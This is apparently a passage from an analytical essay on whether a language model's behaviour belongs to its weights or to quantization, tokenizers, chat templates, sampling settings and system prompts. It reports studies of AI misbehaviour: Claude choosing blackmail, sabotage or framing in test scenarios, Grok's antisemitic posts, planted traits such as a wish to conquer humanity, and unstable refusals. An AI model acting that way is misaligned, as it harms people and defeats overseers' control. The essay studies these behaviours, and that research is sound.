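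The clearest evidence of a changed disposition concerns refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine cases, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Llama 3.2 1B had the largest drop, after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ. AI judges labeled the replies, but a second, stronger judge left all nine cases in the same category.

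The method of rounding seems to matter as much as the number of bits. With a different 4-bit format, from the llama.cpp project, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 3 points. Kadadekar also examined the "refusal direction", a pattern in the hidden values that researchers associate with refusing, in some of the networks. It stayed almost the same in every quantized version examined, including versions that had largely stopped refusing. Finding out whether a quantized model still refuses therefore requires sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals.

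Besides rounding the weights, quantization can change the arithmetic that a server performs. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that caching changed the course of 37 percent of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5 percent with 4-bit weights. But when the 4-bit weights ran through the 16-bit kernels, the rate was not detectably different from the original 16-bit rate. The extra instability therefore came mainly from the code for handling 4-bit numbers rather than from the rounding.

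Some hosts download the original weights file and quantize it only when they load it into memory. The file on disk then has the correct checksum, but the network computes with different numbers. Suppose the quantized model explains how to pick a lock and the original would have refused. A tester who checked only the file would wrongly conclude that identical models had behaved differently.

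## Tokenizer, chat template and sampling

Two services can run the same weights with the same code and still respond differently to the lock question, because they may turn the message into tokens differently or use different methods to pick a token from the network's probabilities.

### One text, many cuts

Most language models today use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. To build the tokenizer, a program starts with single bytes, which for English means single characters. It merges the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. This produces a list of tokens and an ordered list of merges. To tokenize a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in that order, so the same text always gives the same tokens, called its standard tokenization.

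The same token list usually allows other ways to split a string. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, give the example of "cat" with a space in front of it. The standard tokenization is a single token, but the string can also be split into a space and "cat", or into a space, "c" and "at". A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 places to cut, so it has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, or eight for these four characters. The true number is often lower because every piece has to be on the list.

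Changing where the text is cut into tokens is a much milder change than replacing the token list, which would give the network the values for unrelated words. With unusual cuts, each token keeps its proper values and the tokens still spell the same text, but that sequence of tokens appeared rarely or never in training.

### What survives a different cut

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to answer requests, on 20 English benchmarks, cutting the text into tokens in unusual ways. In one condition, they chose a cut at random from all those finer than the standard one. In the other, they cut the text into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests on three models, using six tasks in 27 languages. They recut the whole prompt,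 including the answer choices, except for the system prompt and the template's markers. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

| Study | Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
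| | Qwen3 8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

The models did surprisingly well in English on input that they had not seen in training, but the percentage of its score that a model keeps overstates its performance on multiple-choice tests, where guessing also earns points. On a set of difficult science questions, OLMo 2 scored 77.0 percent with the standard tokenization and 32.4 percent with the text split into single characters. It kept 42 percent of its score, but guessing among four options would have scored about 25 percent.

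Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which lost about twice as much across the 27 languages as it did in English. The tasks differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found large differences between languages within their own tests. Unusual cuts did more damage in languages whose words the tokenizer normally breaks into more pieces, and English was among the more stable languages. Most of the damage remained when the researchers used unusual cuts with almost the same number of tokens as the standard ones, so longer input wasn't the only cause. Larger models did somewhat better. On questions about a text passage, Qwen3 lost 14.6 percent of its score with 4 billion parameters and 10.8 percent with 14 billion.

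Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3 8B further on English questions cut into tokens in many ways, which they regard as an effective remedy. This raised average accuracy across the languages. With random cuts, the best version scored 74.8 percent, up from 71.8 percent. But accuracy with the standard cuts rose too, and the relative loss from random cuts stayed at about 8.6 percent, so the model got better at the task without becoming less sensitive to the cuts.

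Models can score higher on some tasks when their input is split into tokens differently. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of long numbers in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as people do, accuracy at adding ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Splitting program code into single characters raised Llama's score for describing what the code does from 68.6 to 82.9 percent. A low score with the standard tokenization would therefore be poor evidence that the weights can't do long addition.

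For a strong instruction-tuned model working in English, the dispositions to understand a question, recall a fact and write a fluent answer mostly persist when the text is split into tokens differently. How well the model does arithmetic or works with individual letters depends more on the tokenizer, and in many other languages the more general abilities do too. Neither study counted refusals, so their results don't show whether a tendency to decline the lock question would also persist.

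### Why untuned models fail

Base models, trained only to continue text, lack this robustness. When Zheng and colleagues gave one a recipe request split into single characters, its answer began "I aam glade tio hear". Fewer than a third of the words the base models wrote were on a list of the 10,000 most common English words.

The base models had apparently understood the input. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated an oddly cut word 91 percent of the time, and the tuned version 92 percent. But neither version could reliably tell an oddly cut word from a misspelled one. The team's explanation is that both versions process the odd cuts as if they were typing errors. A base model continues the text in the same style, errors included, while a tuned model has learned to answer in good English however the user writes.

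To find out which part of the tuning mattered, the team trained a small Llama model on questions and answers in several formats. With the usual chat template, 79 percent of the words in its answers were on the list of common words. A plain format with the labels "Question" and "Answer" also worked. When the team joined each question and answer without any markers, the figure fell to 7 percent. They removed the markers from both the training data and the test, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training without markers from the effect of testing without them. The result suggests that the model needs some sign of where the user's text ends and its own begins.

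### The chat template

A chat template marks where each message begins and ends and who is speaking. OpenAI (2025) describes harmony, the template for its gpt-oss models. For a simple question, the software writes a marker that opens the message, the word "user", a marker that opens the content, the question, and a marker that closes the message. It then writes the message-opening marker again and the word "assistant", and the network continues from there. Each marker is a single token with its own number on the tokenizer's list.

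The template also carries settings, such as how much gpt-oss reasons before it answers, which the operator chooses with a line like "Reasoning: high" in a system message at the start. Other markers divide the reply into channels, including one for reasoning and one for the final answer. OpenAI warns developers not to show users the reasoning because it was not trained to the same safety standards as the final answer. The same weights are therefore disposed to write different things after different channel markers, and the operator's software has to hide the reasoning from users.

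OpenAI states that gpt-oss will not work correctly without this format. Most users never deal with it, but Kundel notes in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* that companies hosting the model have to convert incoming requests to the format correctly.

### When the template is missing or wrong

A faulty chat template can make a capable model look much weaker than it is. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on the vLLM engine and sent it about 4,000 test requests, many of which called for a tool. The model made 218 successful tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 in the same test on Moonshot's own service.

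The main fault was that the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template declares by name, and this template did not declare the setting that adds the marker. The model therefore continued the user's message in plain text instead of starting a reply. In other cases, vLLM had converted an empty message into a list, and the template inserted the code for that list into the conversation. After Moonshot repaired the template and its configuration, with no change to the weights, successful calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007).

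In most of the failures in the first result, the network didn't receive the marker after which it normally calls a tool, so the stimulus never occurred. These failures therefore don't show that the weights lacked a disposition to call tools, or even that something masked it, just as swinging a hammer at a glass and missing doesn't show whether the glass is fragile. In a few other failures, vLLM discarded usable tool calls because their labels had a slightly unexpected form.

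Leaving out the template can also change how a model describes itself. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, gave eight small open-weight models prompts about themselves, such as "What does it feel like to be you?" An AI judge checked the replies for disclaimers, for example that the writer is only a language model, and for claims of experience, such as "I feel". The table shows the average share of replies that contained each.

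| Weights and format | Disclaimers | Claims to experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruction-tuned weights, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruction-tuned weights, chat template | 53% | 1% |

Instruction tuning raised disclaimers by 24 percentage points when base and tuned models both received plain text. Adding the chat template to the tuned models raised them by another 17 points. In all eight models, disclaimers rose and claims to experience fell with the template. The experiment did not test base models with the template, so it can't show whether the template's markers have an effect of their own or only affect models that have learned to respond to them. It also used only ten prompts on this subject, though each model answered every prompt ten times in each condition.

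In three of the models, Maczan found a pattern in the hidden values that was associated with disclaimers. Without the template, adding this pattern raised the disclaimer rate to at least its level with the template. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 52 to 75 percent. Adding a random pattern of the same size had little effect on two of the models but lowered the rate in the third, a Qwen model, by 25 points, so the evidence for that model is weaker. The tuned weights seem to hold a tendency to disclaim, which the template brings out more strongly.

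The tuned weights produce disclaimers about half the time in one format and about a third of the time in the other, so anyone who quotes a disclaimer rate should name the format. The base weights produced far fewer in plain text. These format-specific rates are facts about the tuned weights, though they don't show whether the disclaimers are true. Maczan therefore goes too far in concluding that what models say about themselves is not a fact about them.

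Omitting the chat template can improve accuracy. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that six models answered the same 200 mathematics questions with and without their templates, and all six were more accurate without them, though the content of the prompts was otherwise the same.

### Is the template part of the stimulus or the bearer?

There are good reasons to count the template as part of the model. It stays the same from one message to the next, developers publish it with the weights, and they train the weights to work with it. Most templates are short texts with gaps for the messages, but a template can also look more like architecture code than like something a user might say. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the template for Moonshot's later model is a Python program that builds the sequence of token numbers directly, and the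 vLLM team had to write its own version to serve the model.

But the template's output is a sequence of tokens, and the network performs the same operations on the markers as on the words between them. Maczan could leave the markers out and still get readable replies, whereas without the architecture code there would have been no replies. Training doesn't make the template part of the weights either, just as a whistle doesn't become part of a dog trained to sit when it hears one, even if the dog ignores a spoken command. If the bearer is the weights, or the weights together with their code, the markers are part of the stimulus.

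If the bearer is the deployed system, the stimulus is the user's message, and the template is one of the parts of the system that process it. "This service rarely calls tools" was true of the engineer's first setup because of the template. Someone choosing a service needs to know that it rarely calls tools, even though this reveals little about Kimi K2's weights.

The developer's template is a more natural standard condition for testing weights than any particular system prompt, because most chat services for a model use the same template but write their own system prompts. The template still isn't neutral, as the mathematics results show. A report should identify the template's version, because developers can revise it. Moonshot repaired Kimi K2's template after publishing it, so two testers who both used the official template could have given the network different tokens.

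### Temperature and top-p

Many services let the operator set a temperature *T*, which divides the network's score *zᵢ* for each token before the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, and lower ones make the most likely token even more likely. The formula is undefined at zero, but as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so engineers use "temperature zero" to mean greedy sampling.

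Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps them from the top until their total probability reaches *p*, and discards the rest. It then scales up the probabilities of the kept tokens so that they add to 1.

Suppose that after the lock question only two tokens are possible. One begins a refusal and has a score of 2, and the other begins an explanation and has a score of 0. Suppose too that the model always finishes the kind of reply it has begun. At temperature 1, the chance of a refusal is

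exp(2) / [exp(2) + exp(0)] = 7.39 / 8.39 = 88%

Other settings give different rates with the same scores. The last column shows the chance that a user who asks once in each of ten new conversations gets at least one explanation.

| Setting | Refusal | Explanation | At least one explanation in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 17% |
| Temperature 1 | 88% | 12% | 72% |
| Temperature 2 | 73% | 27% | 96% |
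| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.85 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.88¹⁰, or 28 percent, so the chance of at least one explanation is 72 percent. With top-p at 0.85, the refusal token's 88 percent probability exceeds the limit by itself, so the software discards the explanation. Raising top-p to 0.90 would make explanations possible again and return the refusal rate to 88 percent.

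The order of the steps can also matter. At temperature 2 and top-p 0.85, software that applies the temperature first keeps both tokens, because the temperature lowers the refusal's probability to 73 percent, while software that applies top-p first discards the explanation. Two services could therefore run the same weights with the same published settings, and one would refuse the lock question every time while the other explained in about a quarter of its replies.

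### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Real refusals also vary in this way, though less neatly. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted in December 2025) tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two standard collections. Each model answered each request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, using five random seeds at each temperature. A seed is the number that starts the random choices in a run. Each model therefore gave 20 replies per request, for a total of 70,080 replies across all four models. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

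Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests got more than one label across the 20 replies. The share was smaller when only the seed varied, averaging 7.8 percent across models at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. These lower figures probably miss some unstable requests, because they are based on only five replies per request at each temperature. A model that refuses a request 95 percent of the time would still have a 77 percent chance of refusing it five times in a row.

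Many of the changes were small. On average, 24.9 percent of requests had mixed labels across all 20 replies. That share falls to 11.4 percent if partial help counts as refusal, and to 17.8 percent if it counts as compliance.

Some of the variation also came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same reply all five times for 154 requests, but the judge labeled nine of those sets inconsistently. At least nine of the model's 81 unstable requests at temperature 0 therefore counted as unstable only because of labeling errors. The same check found only one such case among 643 for Llama 3.1 8B. Rounding and batching probably explain much of the remaining variation at temperature 0.

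In the example with two tokens, a higher temperature makes an explanation more likely, but a real reply takes hundreds of choices, and temperature affects all of them. Larsen found that full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent of replies. Larsen suggests that the models may have become less coherent and so failed to give useful help, in which case the lower rate would not mean that the replies were safer.

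The instability was concentrated in certain requests. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and counted one as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89 percent were unstable, compared with 22 percent of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Across all four models, only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced any full compliance in 20 replies. For those, Larsen expected a median of two tries before the first compliance.

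An average refusal rate doesn't show how refusals are spread across requests. Suppose a model refuses in 88 percent of its replies to a set of 100 requests. It might refuse each request 88 percent of the time, in which case ten tries at each would yield at least one answer to about 72 of them. Or it might always refuse 88 of the requests and always answer the other 12, in which case more tries would yield no new answers. Larsen's results lie between these extremes but closer to the second, with a small group of requests that models answer some of the time. A claim about the lock question therefore needs repeated replies to that question.

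The number of replies needed depends on the sampling procedure. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the most common label of the five seeds for 98.7 percent of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

### No neutral setting

Using the same settings for every model doesn't necessarily remove the sampler's influence, and it can make comparisons misleading. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of models for public transit kiosks, gives an example. With greedy sampling and a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.48, while its predecessor Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.08. Most of this apparent decline, 2.7 points, came from the settings. The newer model reasons at greater length and sometimes ran out of tokens before it reached an answer, and its developer recommends settings other than greedy sampling.

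Outsiders often can't choose the sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. Some values of these settings produce an error. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table that users compiled on OpenAI's forum, shows that the company's reasoning models generally don't allow sampling settings either. Someone who counts Claude Fable 5.2's refusals through Anthropic's service can therefore measure only the combined effect of the weights and the sampling procedure Anthropic chose.

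### What the sampler adds

Given a sequence of tokens, the weights and architecture code determine the probability of each possible next token, apart from the effects of rounding and faults, such as one that made Claude's servers drop the most likely token. Training shapes these probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of three models when asked to choose at random from a stated distribution. The tuned versions' choices were further from the target than the base versions' choices, by a total variation of 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. When the researchers removed the change that tuning had made to the weights, the base model's behavior returned, and when they made the change 25 percent larger, the choices became even worse.

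The sampling procedure adds a rule for choosing outputs from the distribution. In the lock example, the weights and code make a refusal about seven times as likely as an explanation. With greedy sampling, the service never explains, while at temperature 2 it explains about a quarter of the time. The seven-to-one ratio after these tokens can be intrinsic to the weights, provided the claim specifies the code, but the claim that the weights refuse every time is true only with certain sampling procedures.

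Greedy sampling hides how strong the model's preferences are, as near-ties show. Temperature 1 has a better claim to be the standard for what the model prefers, because developers normally train a network to predict text using the probabilities at that temperature. But the file doesn't contain that history, just as it doesn't contain the architecture code.

A user also cannot tell from the replies alone whether a spread of answers comes from the weights or from the temperature. In a network like the small one in the previous section, halving the weights used in the last step would halve every score. Sampling from the altered network at temperature 1 would then give the same refusal rate as sampling from the original at temperature 2.

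The sampler also influences what the network computes next, because each token it picks becomes part of the input. If it picks a token that begins an explanation, the next distribution will probably favor continuing that explanation. The weights determine how the model continues a given text, but that text depends partly on the sampler.

A sampling procedure can enforce rules that the model would otherwise sometimes break. In the repaired Kimi K2 setup, the model still sometimes called tools that the current request hadn't offered, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which, according to vLLM, restricts the sampler to tokens that fit the available tools. Customers of that service would never see the model make this mistake, although its weights remain disposed to make it.

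## System prompts and the character a model shows

A chat template only marks who is speaking, but a system prompt can give an assistant a name, a job, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid. Two services can therefore run the same weights with the same code, template and sampling settings, yet one might seem like a patient tutor and the other like a rude political commentator. Whether either character belongs to the weights depends partly on how we classify the prompt.

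### Three ways to classify a system prompt

Suppose the company whose service recommends a locksmith uses a system prompt that forbids security advice, and the other company's prompt has no such rule.

The system prompt reaches the network as tokens along with the question, so we can count it as part of the stimulus, like the markers of a chat template. If we do, the weights are disposed to refuse when the input is this prompt followed by the lock question. The copy at the other company would also refuse if it received that input, so it has the same disposition, which is therefore intrinsic to the weights.

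We can instead count the prompt as part of the bearer. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025), which presents a method for comparing the values of language models, defines a "model" as a pair (*m*, *p*), where *m* is a language model and *p* is a persona described in a prompt. On this definition, the stimulus is only the user's question. The pair is disposed to refuse the lock question, and so is every duplicate of it, but the weights are only one part of the pair.

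The prompt can also be treated as part of the model's surroundings, like the air defenses outside McKitrick's city. On this reading, the weights are the bearer of the disposition, the question is the stimulus, and the prompt is a condition already in place when the question arrives. The disposition is then extrinsic, because the copy at the first company is disposed to refuse the lock question and its duplicate at the second company isn't.

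| The prompt counts as | Bearer | Stimulus | Is the disposition to refuse intrinsic to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the stimulus | Weights | Prompt and question | Yes |
| Part of the bearer | Weights and prompt | Question | No, it is intrinsic to the pair |
| Standing surroundings | Weights | Question | No, it is extrinsic |

Users rarely see the system prompt, and it stays the same from one conversation to the next, so to them it is more like part of the assistant than part of a question. It also resembles the city's defenses, because an operator can replace it in a minute without touching the weights. But the network has to process the prompt's tokens for each conversation, or reuse results stored earlier, so for the network the prompt isn't a standing condition.

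For learning about the weights, it is best to count the prompt as part of the stimulus, because a tester can then send exactly the same input to other weights and compare. For choosing a product, it is probably better to count the prompt as part of the bearer, since customers only ever use the weights and the prompt together. Treating the prompt as surroundings is natural when someone asks why one copy behaves differently from another, or from how it behaved last week, as companies do when a chatbot suddenly goes wrong.

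### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting from users, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the code that feeds Grok had brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

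xAI ran experiments and identified three instructions as responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to ignore its "core values" for the sake of an engaging reply, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. xAI removed the outdated code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

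xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. This is a plausible account of what had changed. If the weights were the same on July 6 and July 8, they can't explain why Grok behaved differently on the two days, but the prompt update can.

The language model may also have contributed to what happened. The three lines don't mention Jews or Hitler, and another model might have followed them by writing bluntly and informally, or by matching the casual style of a hateful post without repeating the hatred. If so, Grok's weights also made a difference. The only way to find out is to give other models the same instructions and posts. The experiments xAI described were meant to find the harmful lines, so they compared different instructions rather than comparing Grok with other models.

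Some statements by Musk and xAI at the time also suggest that the model itself contributed to the behavior. On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which seems to describe the model's own tendencies. The Decoder reports that the newer Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts while reasoning about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and that xAI intended to correct this in the model itself.

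### The same prompts with different weights

A later experiment with invented characters made the comparison missing for Grok. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about characters who each have two traits. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Acaciawl is fond of owls and acacia trees. The team generated 1,000 documents for each character, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and novel excerpts, and mixed them with ordinary web text. The models learned to predict this text, as in early training, and did not practice answering questions as the characters.

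After this training alone, no test reply showed any character's second habit. The team then wrote three system prompts for each character that asked only for the first habit, for example to explain science like a rubber duck, and mentioned nothing related to the second. An AI judge labeled 100 replies to each prompt. The table shows how often the second habit appeared.

| Second habit | Weights trained on the documents | Weights without that training |
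|---|---|---|
| Discouraging friendships (Ducky) | 45% | 0% |
| Aiming to conquer humanity (Quanquer) | 47% | 0% |
| Preferring acacia trees (Acaciawl) | 56% | 0% |

If a company ran the first set of weights with the rubber-duck prompt, its users would soon complain that a science tutor was telling them to let their friendships drift away. The trouble would begin when the company added the prompt, but the same prompt is harmless with the other weights, so both the prompt and the weights contribute to the problem.

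Hahm and colleagues deliberately planted these associations, using a thousand documents per character, so their result isn't evidence of what was in Grok's weights. It does refute the general inference that if the change was in the prompt, the model wasn't responsible. It also shows that a test without the system prompt can miss the difference between the two sets of weights, because neither set showed the second habit without that prompt.

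### Five models under five personas

Most system prompts that give a model a character are less dramatic. Chang and colleagues compared several with a method designed for traits such as kindness, on which reasonable judges disagree. Two models answer the same question, and a third decides which answer better fits a written list of criteria, which the team calls a constitution. Only the judge sees the criteria. After many such comparisons, with every model both answering and judging, a statistical procedure estimates *Tᵢⱼ*, the degree to which judge *i* trusts the answers of model *j*. Each model's trust score is then

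tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ Tᵢⱼ

where the scores add up to 1. The formula looks circular because the scores appear on both sides, but only one set of scores satisfies it. Its effect is that a judge with a high score counts for more. This assumes that a model that fits the criteria well is also a good judge of them, which Chang and colleagues think is probably true for kindness but may not be for plain speaking.

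One experiment combined five language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3) with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the 25 trust scores, and the language model for 21 percent. The researchers concluded that language models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

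Among these 25 combinations, switching personas would therefore change the score more, on average, than switching models. But like any shares of variance, these figures depend on which models and personas the team compared, so they don't mean that 21 percent of a model's character is intrinsic to its weights.

The model's 21 percent share may overstate what persists across prompts. One model might score well as a Taoist and badly as a corporate assistant, while another does the reverse. This interaction between model and persona does not persist across prompts, but the two published shares add up to 100 percent, so one of them must include any such interaction. If the model's share includes it, the part that persists is smaller than 21 percent. The personas also affected the judging, since each of the 25 combinations judged the others in character, so a different set of personas would have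 changed both the answers and the standards for assessing them.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found the opposite for refusals, where the choice of model mattered more than the system prompt. The two results are compatible because Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts set different priorities for refusing or answering, whereas the EigenBench personas described whole outlooks, such as utilitarian or Taoist, which can be expected to differ on many questions.

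### Prompts that assign an identity

A persona can change the tone of a model's answers without changing much else. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for deeper effects by giving eight models two surveys from human psychology. They say a model has "beliefs" only in the sense that treating it as having them helps predict what it does. One survey has 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other has 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, morality and knowledge, with 119 possible positions.

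Each model took the surveys with no system prompt and then with a single sentence assigning it an identity, such as "You are a philosopher." The AI agent and philosopher identities had no effect on the models' basic beliefs about the world, while the identities of a tax accountant and a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes had small effects. The identities had larger effects on the wider survey, where the tax evasion identity shifted the most positions, particularly on moral and social questions, and the philosopher identity moved models toward a spiritualist view of reality.

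Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined the tax evader identity, so those results come from the other seven models. All eight received the same prompt, and whether a model took on the character depended on the model.

A longer prompt, which described a contemplative outlook based on mindfulness and boundless care in 171 words, had wider effects. Models given this prompt rated the world as safer and more alive, with medium-sized effects, and their answers shifted on more than half of the positions in the wider survey. The largest shifts were toward views the prompt expressed, so some of the change may be the models repeating the prompt.

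Other experiments in 2026 tested whether models would keep an assigned identity. The experimenters gave each of 13 models a system prompt that identified it with, for instance, its weights, its character or the current conversation. The model then rated a switch to each alternative. Models ranked the assigned identity first in 75 to 96 percent of trials, depending on the identity. When the prompt described the model only as an AI assistant with a certain name, they preferred a different identity 84 percent of the time. Some exceptions depended on the weights. GPT-5.2 never gave first place to the identity of all its running copies taken together, even when the prompt assigned it.

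A follow-up planted contradictions in the prompts, such as the claims that the model is the current conversation and that the conversation is an arbitrary limit. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 still rated the contradictory identity they were given above the alternatives in every setup. Claude Opus 4.6 usually pointed out the contradictions, though it sometimes argued that they were productive and kept the identity.

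These ratings show how models write about a proposed switch, which may predict their other behavior poorly. When Chang and colleagues asked eight models to rate their own kindness, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score but ranked sixth when the models judged one another's answers. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score and ranked third in the models' judgments.

### Prompted and trained character

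A developer who wants a warmer assistant can write a system prompt or train the weights, and the results may be hard to tell apart. Chang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same description of a loving character for the prompt, the training and the judging. They converted the trust scores to a scale on which 1500 is an equal share of the trust among the six models in the comparison:

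Score = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(6 × trust score)

The original Llama scored 1426, the lowest of the six. It scored 1579 with the prompt and 1573 with the training. Its share of trust rose from about 11 percent to 26 percent with the prompt and 25 percent with the training.

A copy of the trained Llama weights has the loving character without a prompt, while a copy of the original weights scores 1426 until someone adds the prompt. Being loving *by default* can therefore be intrinsic to the trained weights, but the original weights don't have that disposition. Because the two sets of weights aren't duplicates, this difference is not evidence that either one's dispositions are extrinsic.

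Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, argue that prompting produces a performance, while training changes the model's underlying tendencies. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on 1,000 everyday situations, each with four possible reactions. To create a "paranoid" model, they trained it to pick a suspicious reaction every time, answering only with a number from 1 to 4. They trained a comparison model to pick healthy reactions.

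The effects went well beyond picking numbers. On questions about ambiguous events, the paranoid Llama gave threatening interpretations an average probability of 89 percent, compared with 18 percent for the healthy version. Training also changed the models' completions of sentences such as "People are…" much more than their completions of factual sentences. The changes were more specific than general negativity. The paranoid Qwen put 92 percent of its probability on the paranoid answers in one questionnaire, but only 23 percent on the depressed answers in another.

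When the team instead told the original Qwen model to act paranoid, it mixed suspicious remarks with refusals and reminders that an AI doesn't really experience paranoia. The trained model gave no such reminders. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, it described a boss who had stopped speaking to it and friends who spread rumors.

This part of the study is much weaker than the rest, because Milano and Marocco describe the difference but don't count how often the reminders appeared. Telling a model to *act* paranoid also asks it to perform, and a different prompt might have produced a more convincing performance. The reminders probably came from training, since Maczan found that instruction tuning makes such disclaimers more common. So the prompted model may have shown two characters at once, one from its prompt and one from its training.

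Hahm and colleagues found that prompting can draw on some of the same associations as training. After the models had learned about Ducky and the others, the team trained them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first habit. The second habit then appeared in 23 to 93 percent of replies, depending on the model and the character. With the system prompts and without this extra training, it had appeared in 45 to 56 percent. A prompt can thus bring out traits it doesn't mention, if the weights associate them with traits it does.

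Training changed ratings of the world that single-sentence identities had barely changed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their survey of basic beliefs to Llama 3.1 70B before and after Meta trained it to be an assistant. The assistant version rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the longer contemplative prompt also changed such ratings, so prompts and training may differ more in how long their effects last than in what they can change.

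### How far a trained character reaches

Descriptions of a model's character need to mention prompts because the character it gets from training does not hold in every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested how far its training carries over. The tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goals. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22 percent of cases.

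The team first trained it on about 10,000 very similar situations in which the AI behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15 percent. When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 percent. But the training did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader set of automated audits.

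Training worked better with a different kind of example, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, so Claude itself was never tempted. This achieved the same improvement on the original tests with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did best in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent.

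In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that under another name the model partly detaches from the character that safety training gave it and falls back on what it learned earlier about AIs, much of it from science fiction. The weights were the same under every name, so their disposition to behave well depended partly on a word that any operator might change in a system prompt. Many companies give their assistants their own names.

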